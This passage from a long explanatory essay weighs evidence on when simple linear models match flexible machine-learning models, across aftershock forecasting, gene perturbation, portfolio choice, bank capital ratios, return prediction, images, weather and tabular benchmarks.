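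These probabilities are far too high, because the training data was artificially balanced between cells with and without aftershocks. Only 5.4% of the cells to which the regression gave a probability above 50% had aftershocks. The figure for the network was also 5.4%, for the same reason, so the two tied models both rank places well but give poor probabilities. The regression also includes a steep curve, because it uses the logarithm of distance.

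The network beat Coulomb stress because Coulomb stress was a weak baseline. Members of the same team had already reached an AUC of about 0.85 in 2017 with single measures of stress. According to the 2018 abstract, reproduced in Harvard FAS Research Computing's *deep learning of aftershock patterns*, each of three simple stress measures explained over 98% of the variance in the network's predictions. DeVries and colleagues saw this as an insight into what triggers aftershocks. Mignan and Broccardo replied that the 2017 work had already identified those measures.

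Synced (2019) describes a heated dispute in which a data scientist, Rajiv Shah, criticised the network's methods and its developers responded by questioning his knowledge of earthquakes.

Similarly, in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), a neural network forecast weekly earthquake counts better than a linear baseline until the baseline had a separate constant for each place, which let it learn that some places have more earthquakes than others. However, Human Progress' *ai predicts how many earthquake aftershocks will strike* quotes a *Nature* report on three deep-learning models that beat a leading conventional forecasting model, though the findings were preliminary and applied only to limited situations.

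### Cells

Biologists can switch a gene on or off in a cell and measure how this changes the activity of thousands of other genes. Testing every gene and combination would cost too much, so they would like to predict the results. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, which are trained on data from millions of cells before being adapted to a task.

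The first test used an experiment that switched on 100 genes one at a time and 124 genes pairs together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The baseline added the effects of the two single genes on a logarithmic scale. If one gene raises the log activity of a third gene by 0.5 and another raises it by 0.3, the baseline predicts that the pair will raise it by 0.8. All seven models had clearly larger errors than this baseline, which used no data on pairs.

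The baseline adds logarithms, so it already allows for one kind of interaction. In the full data, only 5,035 of 124,000 measured responses (4%) clearly differed from the sum. A flexible model could do better by predicting these exceptions, but none of the seven models predicted them better than a baseline that always predicts no change.

The second test used genes that were not switched off in the training data. No deep model consistently beat a linear model, or even a prediction of the average response across the training genes. The only method that consistently beat the rest was a linear model that also used results from the same kind of experiment in another cell type.

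The deep models may have had some room to improve. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used default settings where possible, limited fine-tuning to three days and tested on only four data sets, all from cancer cells. They asked the models' developers to check the code, and one team sent a correction. It made that team's model less accurate, so the paper reports the original result.

Most of the later debate has been about how to measure success. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that common measures reward models for predicting the average response. Suppose switching off one gene raises the activity of a third gene by 1.2, and switching off another raises it by 0.8.

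| Model | Predictions | Average squared error | Which gene has the larger effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 and 0 | 1.04 | Can't tell |
| Average response | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.04 | Can't tell |
| Flexible model | 1.4 and 1.2 | 0.10 | Right |

The average has the lowest squared error, but it can't help a biologist choose which gene to target. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established deep models across ten data sets. It attributes part of the models' apparent success to changes that most of the altered cells share. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) therefore recommends scoring each responding gene separately, so that a model has to rank the interventions that might affect that gene.

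Some newer models have done better under improved measures. *OCCAM* (2026) compared five deep models and four simple baselines on three types of cell. The model it introduces was the best at telling interventions apart in all three types, and it came first in 5 of 12 comparisons. In one type of cell, however, the average error in predicted gene activity was at least 0.14 for every deep model, but 0.014 when the average of untreated cells was used as the prediction.

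Measures that focus on the differences between interventions don't always favour deep models either. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a trivial linear baseline beat every tested deep model on such measures. *VCBench* (2026) tested nine models on new interventions and found that simple baselines were still competitive and that the ranking depended on the measure. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, concludes that the question is still open. The evidence now favours deep models for some uses, such as telling interventions apart in new cell types, but it doesn't support the claim that they predict better in general.

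### Distortions in both directions

A comparison can favour a simple or a complex model for reasons unrelated to how well the model would predict in use. The review of clinical studies found bias mainly in favour of machine learning, but these five cases include bias in both directions.

| Source of distortion | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Civil war data with missing values filled in | Favours the flexible model |
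| Weak baseline | Coulomb stress for aftershocks | Favours the flexible model |
| Little effort on the linear model | Civil war regressions designed for explanation | Favours the flexible model |
| Little effort on the flexible model | Default settings for the cell models | Favours the linear model |
| Measure that rewards averages | Squared error across all genes | Favours simple baselines |
| Measure too coarse to show a gain | Accuracy for rare violent crime | Makes the models look equal |

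Competitions like the Fragile Families Challenge avoid several of these problems. Entrants never see the test outcomes, all entries are scored on the same measure, and each team has a reason to tune its model well. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend this format where possible. A competition can't correct a badly chosen measure, though, and they warn that competitors may pursue a better score at the expense of everything else.

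Readers can also check whether the baseline includes obvious predictors, such as each place's usual rate of earthquakes or, for a child's outcome at 15, the same outcome at 9. If a flexible model beats only a baseline that lacks this information, its lead may have nothing to do with modeling curves or interactions.

### Unpredictable outcomes and adequate lines

A linear and a nonlinear model can also perform equally well in a fair comparison because the predictors contain little information about the outcome. We can't distinguish this from a case where a linear model is sufficient unless we know how well the best possible model would do.

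The aftershock models come closest to showing that a linear form is enough. The neural network and a formula with one or two predictors both rank places well, and the formula captures almost everything the network learned. Mignan and Broccardo note that the AUC seems to level off at 0.85 to 0.86. They argue that errors in the estimated stresses limit any model that uses them, so better measurements might still raise the AUC.

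Every method predicted the Fragile Families outcomes poorly, so we can't infer much from the results about whether the true relationships are linear. The outcomes may still be predictable in principle. The teams had outcomes for only about 2,100 families and six times as many variables, so they may have missed real but weak patterns. The outcomes were also self-reported, and errors in those reports would limit every model's accuracy.

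Other kinds of information might help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used language models to analyse essays by British children born in 1958. The predictions were about as good as, or better than, those from genetic data or expert assessments. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) conducted in-depth interviews with 40 families from a long-running study to look for what the surveys had missed. But records from before age 9 contain no sign of some life-changing events, such as an accident at 14.

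With cells, the models seem to be far from the limit. *The Delta Gap* predicted the effect of a new intervention from similar ones in the training data. The predictions had a correlation of 0.21 with the real changes when a model chose the similar interventions, and 0.59 when the researchers chose them by looking at the real changes. The second figure is too high, because choosing this way also matches some of the noise, but the gap suggests that the training data contain much more useful information than the model used.

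On Dressel and Farid's reoffending data, the best model was right 68% of the time, while predicting that no one would be arrested would have been right 52% of the time. In other data, adding risk factors raised the AUC, which suggests that more information can still improve predictions. The civil war data contain too few wars to show how accurate predictions could get.

Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check first whether the accuracy they can achieve is good enough for the decision. A model that explains 5% of the variance in layoffs may not be accurate enough, and if it isn't, the fact that a simple model predicts as well as a complex one doesn't justify using either.

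## Simple rules and estimated models in finance

Forecasts of share returns rarely explain more than 5% of the variance, according to *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026). Investors can still profit from such forecasts because they can act on them month after month. But with so much noise, errors in estimating a model can easily outweigh the model's benefits.

### Dividing money equally

In the 1950s, the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to choose the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given level of risk. The method requires estimates of the average return and variance of every asset, and of the correlation between every pair. For 25 assets, that means 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 correlations, or 350 estimates. The simple alternative, which economists call 1/N, puts an equal share of the money in each of the N assets and requires no estimates.

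Suppose two funds both have a standard deviation of 20% a year, and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. Their expected returns, above what a safe investment pays, are 6% and 5%. The best portfolio then puts 136% of the investor's money in the first fund and −36% in the second, which means borrowing shares in the second fund and selling them to buy more of the first. If the investor's estimates swap the two expected returns, the portfolio's weights are swapped too. The table compares Sharpe ratios, the average return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation.

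| Portfolio | First fund | Second fund | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates | 136% | −36% | 0.30 |
| Equal division | 50% | 50% | 0.28 |
| Estimates the wrong way round | −36% | 136% | 0.22 |

Correct estimates gain 0.02 over equal division, and reversed ones lose 0.06. The investor would need 80 years of records to measure the difference between the funds' average returns with a standard error of one percentage point.

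*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 portfolio models on seven data sets. Several of the models were designed to reduce estimation error, but none of the 14 was consistently better than equal division on Sharpe ratio, turnover (the amount of trading) or certainty-equivalent return (the safe return an investor would accept instead).

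They also calculated how much data an estimated portfolio would need to beat the simple rule. It would need over 3,000 months, or 250 years, for 25 assets (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021, *Taking uncertainty seriously*) and about five centuries for 50 assets (Harford, 2026, *The surprising power of simple predictions*). The calculation is based on US shares and assumes that average returns and correlations stay the same for centuries. If they change, even that much data might not be enough.

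Like Dawes's comparisons, this one is between two weighted sums, so it shows nothing about curves or interactions.

Later researchers reported several rules that beat equal division. Errors in the estimated average returns do the most damage, so one rule is to ignore the averages and choose the portfolio with the lowest variance. For 25 assets, this removes only 25 of the 350 estimates. An investor can also mix an estimated portfolio with an equal one, much as an analyst can shrink regression weights towards equal weights. Benefits Canada, a trade publication, argues that equal division ignores essential investment knowledge and that better inputs can improve an optimised portfolio.

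A rule can also perform better because its developers happened to test it on favourable data. Li therefore compared 13 of the supposedly better rules with equal division across many data sets. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original study and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*. Markowitz once split his own pension contributions equally between stocks and bonds. Equal division is best seen as a baseline that is hard to beat, not as the best possible portfolio.

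### Two measures of a bank's capital

A bank's capital is roughly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with £100 billion of assets and £4 billion of capital has a leverage ratio (capital divided by total assets) of 4%, and it becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than 4% of their value.

Regulators also use a risk-weighted ratio, which gives safer assets less weight. Under Basel I, the international agreement of 1988, a company loan counted in full and a mortgage at half. Banks needed capital of at least 8% of the weighted total, or £8 for a £100 company loan and £4 for a £100 mortgage. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks use their own models. A bank groups its borrowers into grades and estimates each grade's chance of default within a year. A formula then sets the capital so that losses should exceed it only once in 1,000 years.

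Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England criticised this approach in a speech, *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012). Haldane and Madouros estimated that a large bank's models could contain several million parameters. The data typically covered 20 to 30 years for loans and less than five years for market prices, whereas a full crisis cycle might last 20 to 30 years. They expected such models to overfit, and wanted simpler risk weights and a leverage ratio with at least equal standing.

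### Which measure predicted failures in 2008

Haldane and Madouros examined about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets before the financial crisis. The 37 that failed had entered the crisis with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', but the two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

Aikman and colleagues extended this work to 116 banks, 42 of which failed, in 25 countries. For each measure, they found the cut-off that best separated failures from survivors. The cut-off for the leverage ratio was 4.15%, which correctly flagged 74% of the failures and wrongly flagged 35% of the survivors. The last column of the table gives the percentage of failures correctly flagged minus the percentage of survivors wrongly flagged, with rounding.

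| Measure at the end of 2006 | Median, failed banks | Median, survivors | Failures caught minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.5% | 4.7% | 40 points |
| Market value of shares / total assets | 8.1% | 11.9% | 40 points |
| Loans / deposits | 1.69 | 1.19 | 34 points |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 7.9% | 8.3% | 22 points |
| Net stable funding ratio | 0.91 | 0.92 | 14 points |

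The net stable funding ratio uses a detailed set of weights to compare the stable funding a bank has with the amount it needs. It did much worse than the plain ratio of loans to deposits.

This is weaker evidence against modelled risk than it looks. Aikman and colleagues point out that banks still reported their capital ratios on a Basel I basis in those years, so the leverage ratio beat a measure that used a few fixed risk weights, not one that used internal models. The researchers also tested the cut-offs on the same banks and crisis they had used to set them.

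The ranking reversed among 8,500 mostly small US banks, 442 of which failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio was not a significant predictor. Haldane and Madouros suggest two possible reasons. US banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets that only the weighted ratio would reflect. Alternatively, risk weights may work better for simple banks.

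They also used these banks to test a logistic regression with five indicators of a bank's health. When fitted to 100 banks, it predicted failures among other banks worse than any of the five indicators alone, and worse than assuming the same risk for every bank. A sample of 100 would contain only about five failures, far too few to estimate five weights. When fitted to 1,000 banks, the regression predicted better than the constant risk but still worse than a single measure of liquidity.

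Aikman and colleagues compared a regression with a short decision tree, a nonlinear rule that checks one measure at a time. Neither was reliably better on held-out banks. The regression did better than the computer-built tree when they used four measures, but the tree tended to do better when they used three.

### Models that forget the last crisis

Aikman and colleagues tested the internal models on a large simulated portfolio of company loans, using default rates from 1920 to 2011. The simulated bank estimated each grade's default risk from the previous five years, the minimum period Basel II allowed. Its losses exceeded its capital in about 1% of years, ten times the intended rate. Losses never exceeded capital under the fixed weights of Basel I.

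The fixed weights also required about 50% more capital on average, which would make any rule look safer. Aikman and colleagues therefore rescaled the simpler Basel II weights, which depend on outside credit ratings, so that they required the same average capital as the model. The simple weights still did better overall. The model did better only for the lowest-rated loans, where it required two to three times as much capital.

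The model failed because a few calm years lowered its estimates of default risk, so required capital fell just before losses returned. Data on more borrowers from those years would not have fixed this, because the model had overfitted to the conditions of that period. With about 20 years of data, the failure rate fell to the intended level. Stopping each estimate from falling below half its historical average also helped. Losses then exceeded capital only for the lowest-rated loans, and the model generally required less capital than the simple weights did.

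### Moving into riskier assets

The main objection to a leverage ratio is that it requires the same capital for a government bond as for a risky loan. If the ratio is what limits a bank, the bank can earn more by replacing the bond with the loan, which makes the ratio a poorer guide to the bank's safety. Haldane and Madouros accept this point, which is why they wanted both ratios on a more equal footing. A flat ratio is also most burdensome for lenders with safe assets. In *FPC Leverage Ratio Review*, the Building Societies Association asks for a requirement that differs between lenders. Its members held about £325 billion in total assets, including about £240 billion in home mortgages.

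Banks can exploit risk weights. Basel I gave every loan in a category the same weight, so banks had a reason to keep the riskiest ones, which paid more interest for the same capital. Internal models let a bank influence its own weights, and at some banks the weight on mortgages fell to 5%. With a capital requirement of 8%, a £100 mortgage then needed only 40p of capital. Sweden and Norway responded by setting minimum mortgage weights of 25% and 35%.

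Basel III, agreed in 2010, made risk-weighted capital the main test and a leverage ratio of 3% the backstop. Haldane and Madouros thought 3% was too low. They calculated that a ratio of about 4% would have best separated the banks that failed in the crisis from those that survived, and that the largest banks would have needed over 7% to guard against failure. Smith (2020), in *The leverage ratio*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, concludes that the leverage requirement does not seem to have caused excessive risk-taking.

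### The case for more parameters than months

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) make the opposite case in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They prove, under their assumptions, that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. Their best-known example forecasts the US stock market one month ahead:

1. The researchers start with 15 predictors, such as inflation, interest rates and last month's return.
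2. A computer draws 15 random weights, adds up the predictors using those weights, and takes the sine and cosine of the sum. Doing this 6,000 times produces 12,000 new predictors, called random Fourier features.
3. Ridge regression fits a weight for each feature, using only the previous 12 months.
4. An investor buys shares in proportion to the forecast, and repeats the process the next month.

The argument is that each added feature reduces the model's bias, and that the variance also falls once there are more features than months (the double descent described earlier). In the slides *The Virtue of Complexity* (2022), Kelly and colleagues compare this with the success of very large image and language models.

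Forecasts can also be profitable despite large squared errors. If every forecast is ten times too large, the squared error is very large. But the investor's gains and losses grow by the same factor, so the Sharpe ratio does not change.

In data from 1926 to 2020, the strategy performed better as it used more features. Its most complex version earned significantly more than its exposure to the market would explain. *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) reports the same general pattern for every asset class studied, even with fewer than 20 observations and tens of thousands of predictors.

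### What the 12,000 features do

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, reproduced the result but explained it differently. When a regression without a penalty has more features than months, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in its training data. Past months get more weight if their predictors resemble today's. For random Fourier features, the similarity is approximately

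exp(−2 × distance²)

where the distance is between the two months' original 15 predictors. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and only 0.14 at a distance of 1. Most of the predictors change slowly, so the most similar month is usually the latest one. The forecast is therefore high when the market has recently risen, which investors call momentum. When the predictors fluctuate more, all the past months look less similar and the investor takes a smaller position.

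Nagel wrote this as a simple rule that averages the last 12 returns, with weights declining steadily from 12/78 to 1/78, and divides the result by the recent variance of the predictors. The rule performed slightly better than the complex strategy with 12,000 features. Once Nagel accounted for the rule's returns, about two thirds of the complex strategy's extra return disappeared, and the rest was not statistically significant.

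He then altered the historical returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that learned from its training data should have bet against recent rises, but the complex model kept betting on momentum and lost money. This is strong evidence that the strategy succeeded because a pattern built into the method happened to suit the real market, and not because of anything the model learned from 12 months of data.

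*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the complex model did not significantly beat a forecast equal to the average return over the last 12 months. The table gives the Sharpe ratios. Both regressions use the penalty that worked best for Kelly and colleagues.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
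| Average of the last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Linear regression, 15 predictors | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Regression on 12,000 random features | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The linear and nonlinear models perform about equally well here because the penalty reduces both almost to the 12-month average. When Guo and colleagues used cross-validation to set the complex model's penalty, the result was the largest one available in 48% of months. With penalties set this way, the model's 12,000 weights typically behaved like two or three ordinary parameters. Since 1975, all the forecasts have done worse than holding the market.

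Guo and colleagues also show that double descent can occur when there is nothing to learn. In a simplified model with unrelated features and completely unpredictable returns, a regression without a penalty adds an error of

noise variance / (features per month − 1)

This doubles the error with 24 features and 12 months, but adds only 0.1% with 12,000 features. The forecast improves as features are added because it approaches the plain average, so falling error alone is not evidence that a complex model has found a pattern. Guo and colleagues also replaced the predictors with ones from other, randomly chosen periods. About two thirds of these scrambled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the original.

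### The authors' answers

Nagel summarises several other criticisms. Jonathan Berk objected that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 random sets of features, and no investor could earn that average. Daniel Buncic found that performance no longer rises with complexity when the forecasts from the different sets are averaged before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud answered that averaging many small models effectively creates one complex model, so Buncic's simple models were not really simple. This is a fair reply to Buncic, but it does not affect Nagel's result, which concerns models so large that the order of averaging hardly matters.

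In their general reply, *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Malamud and Kelly maintain that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from effective complexity, which also depends on regularisation. This distinction explains how a model with 12,000 weights can avoid failing badly when it is fitted to 12 months of data, but Guo and colleagues make much the same point.

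According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud also argue that rules based on the volatility of the predictors describe the strategy better than Nagel's momentum rule does. Guo and colleagues tested two such rules, and neither earned a significant extra return once they accounted for the 12-month average.

The criticisms do not refute the theorem, because a complex model can still outperform a simple one when returns contain a complicated pattern and there is enough data to learn it. Nagel accepts that the method could find real patterns with a much longer record, and perhaps with a shorter one if it learns from many individual stocks at once. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) reports gains in a related problem, estimating a model that prices assets. A version that selects a small share of its features achieved a higher Sharpe ratio than one that keeps them all, but only when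 there were very many features to choose from.

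## Where nonlinear models clearly win

Linear scores do much worse than nonlinear models on raw photographs, recorded speech and written text. The margins are far too large for tuning or a weak baseline to explain. People can usually say what a picture shows, so the picture contains nearly everything needed to predict its label. Monthly share returns are near the opposite extreme. They are almost all noise, so a flexible model has little to find in them.

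### Inputs that matter only together

A computer stores a greyscale photograph as a grid of brightness values, one for each pixel. The useful information for telling cats from dogs is in how pixels compare with their neighbours. A single pixel is almost useless, because either animal can be light or dark and can sit anywhere in the frame.

The difficulty arises with only two pixels. Suppose a program must tell whether two neighbouring pixels match, which is a first step towards finding an object's edge. Each pixel is dark (0) or light (1), and the linear score has weights a and b and a constant c.

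| First pixel | Second pixel | Match? | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | c |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | a + b + c |
| 1 | 0 | No | a + c |
| 0 | 1 | No | b + c |

To identify matches, the score would have to be higher in both matching rows than in both of the others. But the two matching scores add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the other two, so both pairs have the same average whatever the weights. If the four cases are equally common, a linear score can do no better than predict a 50% chance of a match every time.

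An analyst who knows about the problem can fix it by adding one predictor that equals 1 when the pixels match, but this doesn't work for whole images. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set, have 784 pixels each, which form 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples, and nobody can list the ones that matter. A camera also records every pixel, whether or not anyone expects it to be useful, so Hand's argument that such patterns are rare because people choose their predictors doesn't apply.

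In 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues reported that a linear classifier misread 12% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, while a neural network misread under 1%. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph showed. The winner, a neural network, missed 15% of the time, and the runner-up, which used features researchers had designed by hand, missed 26%.

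Speech is similar. A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second, and a recording of a vowel can start at any point in the sound wave's cycle, so any one reading is as likely to be above average as below. A weighted sum of the readings therefore has the same average for every vowel.

Nonlinear models have a smaller advantage on text, because single words carry meaning. In a well-known collection of film reviews, linear scores based on counts of words and word pairs correctly classify about 91% as favourable or unfavourable, compared with about 96% for later language models. But "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same word counts, so a score based only on single words is the same for both.

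The final layer of most of these neural networks is itself a linear score. The earlier layers turn pixels or words into predictors for which a weighted sum is enough. Schulz and Ritter point out that a linear model fitted to the features of an already trained network can rival training the whole network. The evidence from images is therefore against linear scores of raw inputs. A linear score needs good predictors, and for images a network constructs them much better than people do.

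### Weather

The temperature in a town changes partly because the wind brings in warmer or colder air. This effect equals the wind speed multiplied by how quickly temperature changes along the wind's path. The wind can blow either way, and the warmer air can lie in either direction, so this is like the earlier example, in which a linear score explains none of the product of two predictors ranging from −1 to 1. The equations of the atmosphere contain many such products.

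Weather services have long solved these equations by simulation, so the main comparison today is between simulations and neural networks. GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It beat the leading simulation, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast period. A later network, GenCast, estimates probabilities and beat the centre's probabilistic forecasts on 97% of 1,320 such combinations. In February 2025 the centre began running its own neural network alongside its simulation, and it reported gains of up to 20% on some measures.

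These comparisons show that a flexible model can learn a strongly nonlinear system well enough to compete with a simulation built on the system's known equations, given decades of good measurements and physical laws that don't change. None of them includes a linear score, so they don't measure how much less accurate one would be.

### Ordinary tables of data

Large benchmarks now test models on tables like those Dawes and Hand used, with columns such as grades and income. For one of these benchmarks, *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Most of the others were duplicates, too small, not really tables, or not real prediction tasks. The team tried up to 200 random settings for each model that has settings to tune, including the linear one, and also averaged the best versions into an ensemble.

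TabArena and its larger successor BeyondArena, introduced in *Beyond IID*, rank models by Elo, a rating system from chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 10 tables out of 11. Elo doesn't reflect the size of each win, so the benchmarks also report a gap. This is the percentage by which the best method's error on each table is lower than the model's, averaged over all tables. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC, so a model with an AUC of 0.80 has a gap of 30% on a table where the best method reaches 0.86.

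The October 2026 results below come from Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*. All the models except the two pretrained ones are tuned ensembles.

| Model | TabArena rank, of 99 | Gap | BeyondArena rank, of 41 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1 | 4% | 1 | 8% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 4 | 8% | 3 | 11% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 21 | 15% | 12 | 15% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 25 | 17% | 19 | 17% |
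| Linear or logistic regression | 94 | 34% | 37 | 29% |

The ranks make linear models look slightly worse than they are, because many entries are versions of the same few programs. The gaps are also measured from the best of many methods on each table, and luck helps decide which method that is. But LightGBM's gap is measured the same way, and it is about half as large on TabArena. Linear models do worst with numerical outcomes. The best linear entry ranked 97th of 99 on TabArena's 13 tables with such outcomes.

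Results on individual data sets vary widely around the averages. The next table gives results for eight data sets from the 2025 version of TabArena. It includes the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a learned curve for each predictor and a surface for selected pairs of predictors. The first five rows are AUCs, where higher is better, and the last three are typical errors (root mean squared error), where lower is better.

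| Outcome | Linear | Curves and pairs | LightGBM | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor gives blood again | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| Diabetes | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| German bank customer is a bad risk | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Polish company goes bankrupt | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| Strength of concrete | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.12 |
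| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Temperature at which a material superconducts | 17.3 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 9.1 |

In the first three rows, the linear model does about as well as the others, given that AUCs vary by 0.02 to 0.03 between test splits. In the last three, its errors are nearly double those of the best model, or larger. The number of cases can't explain this difference. The blood, diabetes and German credit data have between 748 and 1,000 cases, and the concrete and wing data have 1,030 and 1,503.

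A better explanation is that the wing data contain little noise. They come from a wind tunnel, and the best model explains about 98% of the variance in loudness, while the linear model explains about 53%. The number of cases a larger model needs depends on the strength of the pattern and the noise around it. In the earlier example, where 45 interactions explained 4% of the variance, the larger model needed roughly 850 cases to beat a fitted linear score. If the linear score explained 53% and the interactions another 45%, the same formula would put the break-even point at about 60 cases.

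The model in the curves-and-pairs column closes about 80% of the distance between the linear model and the best result on the Polish bankruptcy data, and more than 90% on concrete. Across all of TabArena in October 2026, its gap was 21%, compared with 17% for LightGBM and 34% for the linear model. Dimitriadis and colleagues' smooth model, which is of the same general type and filled gaps in data better than boosted trees, ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tables. Much of the advantage of flexible models on ordinary tables therefore seems to come from fairly simple curves and pairwise interactions.

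An analyst could add some of these to a linear score by hand, such as the ratio of water to cement, which engineers know affects concrete's strength. Erickson and colleagues didn't design new predictors for each table, and they warn that doing so could change the rankings. The benchmarks therefore test linear models without the expert preparation that produced some of the ties described earlier.

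### Pretrained models for tables

The highest-ranked models in both benchmarks had already learned from millions of other tables, most or all of them artificial. Cheng and colleagues describe how such a model learns:

1. A program draws a random diagram of causes, in which each quantity depends on some of the others through a random function, such as a smooth curve or a set of decision trees.
2. The program generates rows of data from the diagram. It makes some of the quantities predictors and one the outcome, and leaves out the rest.
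3. A neural network receives some rows with their outcomes and predicts the outcomes of other rows from the same table. The training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors, then moves on to new tables.
4. After training, the weights stay fixed. A user supplies a real table with known outcomes, along with the new cases, and the network predicts the new outcomes directly.

TabAbax need not overfit a dataset of 500 patients, even though it has about 29 million weights, because it estimates none of them from those patients. Its training recipe uses about 35 million artificial tables instead. Its predictions approximate a Bayesian average over all the mechanisms that could have generated those tables, and mechanisms that fit the user's rows better count for more. When there are few rows, many mechanisms fit about equally well, and averaging them gives a cautious prediction.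 With more rows, the average can follow more detailed patterns.

This is a learned form of regularisation. In the earlier example with 161 cases, the analyst had to know how strong the interactions typically were to work out that 17% of each estimate was worth keeping. A pretrained model learns this kind of information from its artificial tables, so the small-sample argument is much weaker against it than against a model trained from scratch.

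However, a model trained on artificial tables can do worse than a linear score if interactions in those tables are much larger than in the real data. Suppose their variance were four times as large. The model would keep about 45% of each estimate instead of the correct 17%. Its added error would be 0.052, compared with 0.033 for the correct fraction and 0.040 for the linear score, which leaves the interactions out.

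Cheng and colleagues found evidence that the artificial tables matter a great deal. They retrained an existing model on better tables without changing its design. Its rating rose by 228 points on numerical outcomes, where it would be expected to beat the old version on about 79% of tables, but by only 12 points on classification.

In *Beyond IID*, pretrained models did about equally well on tables with a few hundred rows and tables with tens of thousands. They fell behind only on tables with more than 100,000 rows, where tuned neural networks did best. Their weakness on unfamiliar groups is less certain, because there were only 18 grouped data sets and only 5% of the differences between pairs of methods were statistically clear. Newer models have narrowed these gaps. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its model matches the best alternatives on later cases and unfamiliar groups when tables have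 no more than 100,000 rows. By October 2026, pretrained models held the top 11 places on BeyondArena.

These models may be less suited to noisy outcomes than one would expect from their ranks. The program that generates TabAbax's artificial tables discards any table whose outcome can't be learned from its predictors. Cheng and colleagues warn that this may leave a gap for tasks with weak signals and a lot of noise, and they say many real data sets are like this.

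### Forecasting competitions

Since 1982, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run the M competitions, in which entrants forecast large collections of time series. For decades, simple methods matched or beat complicated ones. A typical simple method is exponential smoothing, a linear score that forecasts the next value as a weighted average of past values, with weights that shrink with age, such as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

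The fourth competition, M4, was held in 2018 and used 100,000 time series. None of the six entries that relied on machine learning alone beat a benchmark that averaged three kinds of exponential smoothing. The winning entry, by Slawek Smyl, combined exponential smoothing for each series with a neural network trained on many series, and its error was about 9% lower than the benchmark's.

In M5, two years later, teams forecast daily sales of 3,049 products at ten Walmart stores. The winner used boosted trees and was 22% more accurate than the best benchmark, again exponential smoothing. Only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark. The gains were much smaller for single products in single stores, where daily sales depend heavily on chance, than for total sales.

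The learned models improved partly because they were trained on more data. Earlier entrants usually fitted each series separately, and a series might have only a few dozen values. Smyl's network and the M5 models could learn a shared pattern, such as the effect of a holiday, from thousands of series, and the M5 data also included prices and special events. Pretrained forecasting models such as Amazon's Chronos learn from large collections of unrelated series, and models of this type now lead public benchmarks. But in M6, where teams forecast how shares and funds would rank by return, only about 23% of teams beat a benchmark that gave every asset the same probabilities.

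### What risk data usually lack

Flexible models won these contests when they had many cases relative to the strength of the pattern, accurate inputs, relationships that held from training to testing, and outcomes that depended little on chance. Schulz and Ritter describe the window in which flexible models help as narrow, even though their conditions don't include stable relationships. The scientific and engineering problems that Friedman had in mind in his *Comment* tend to have stable relationships.

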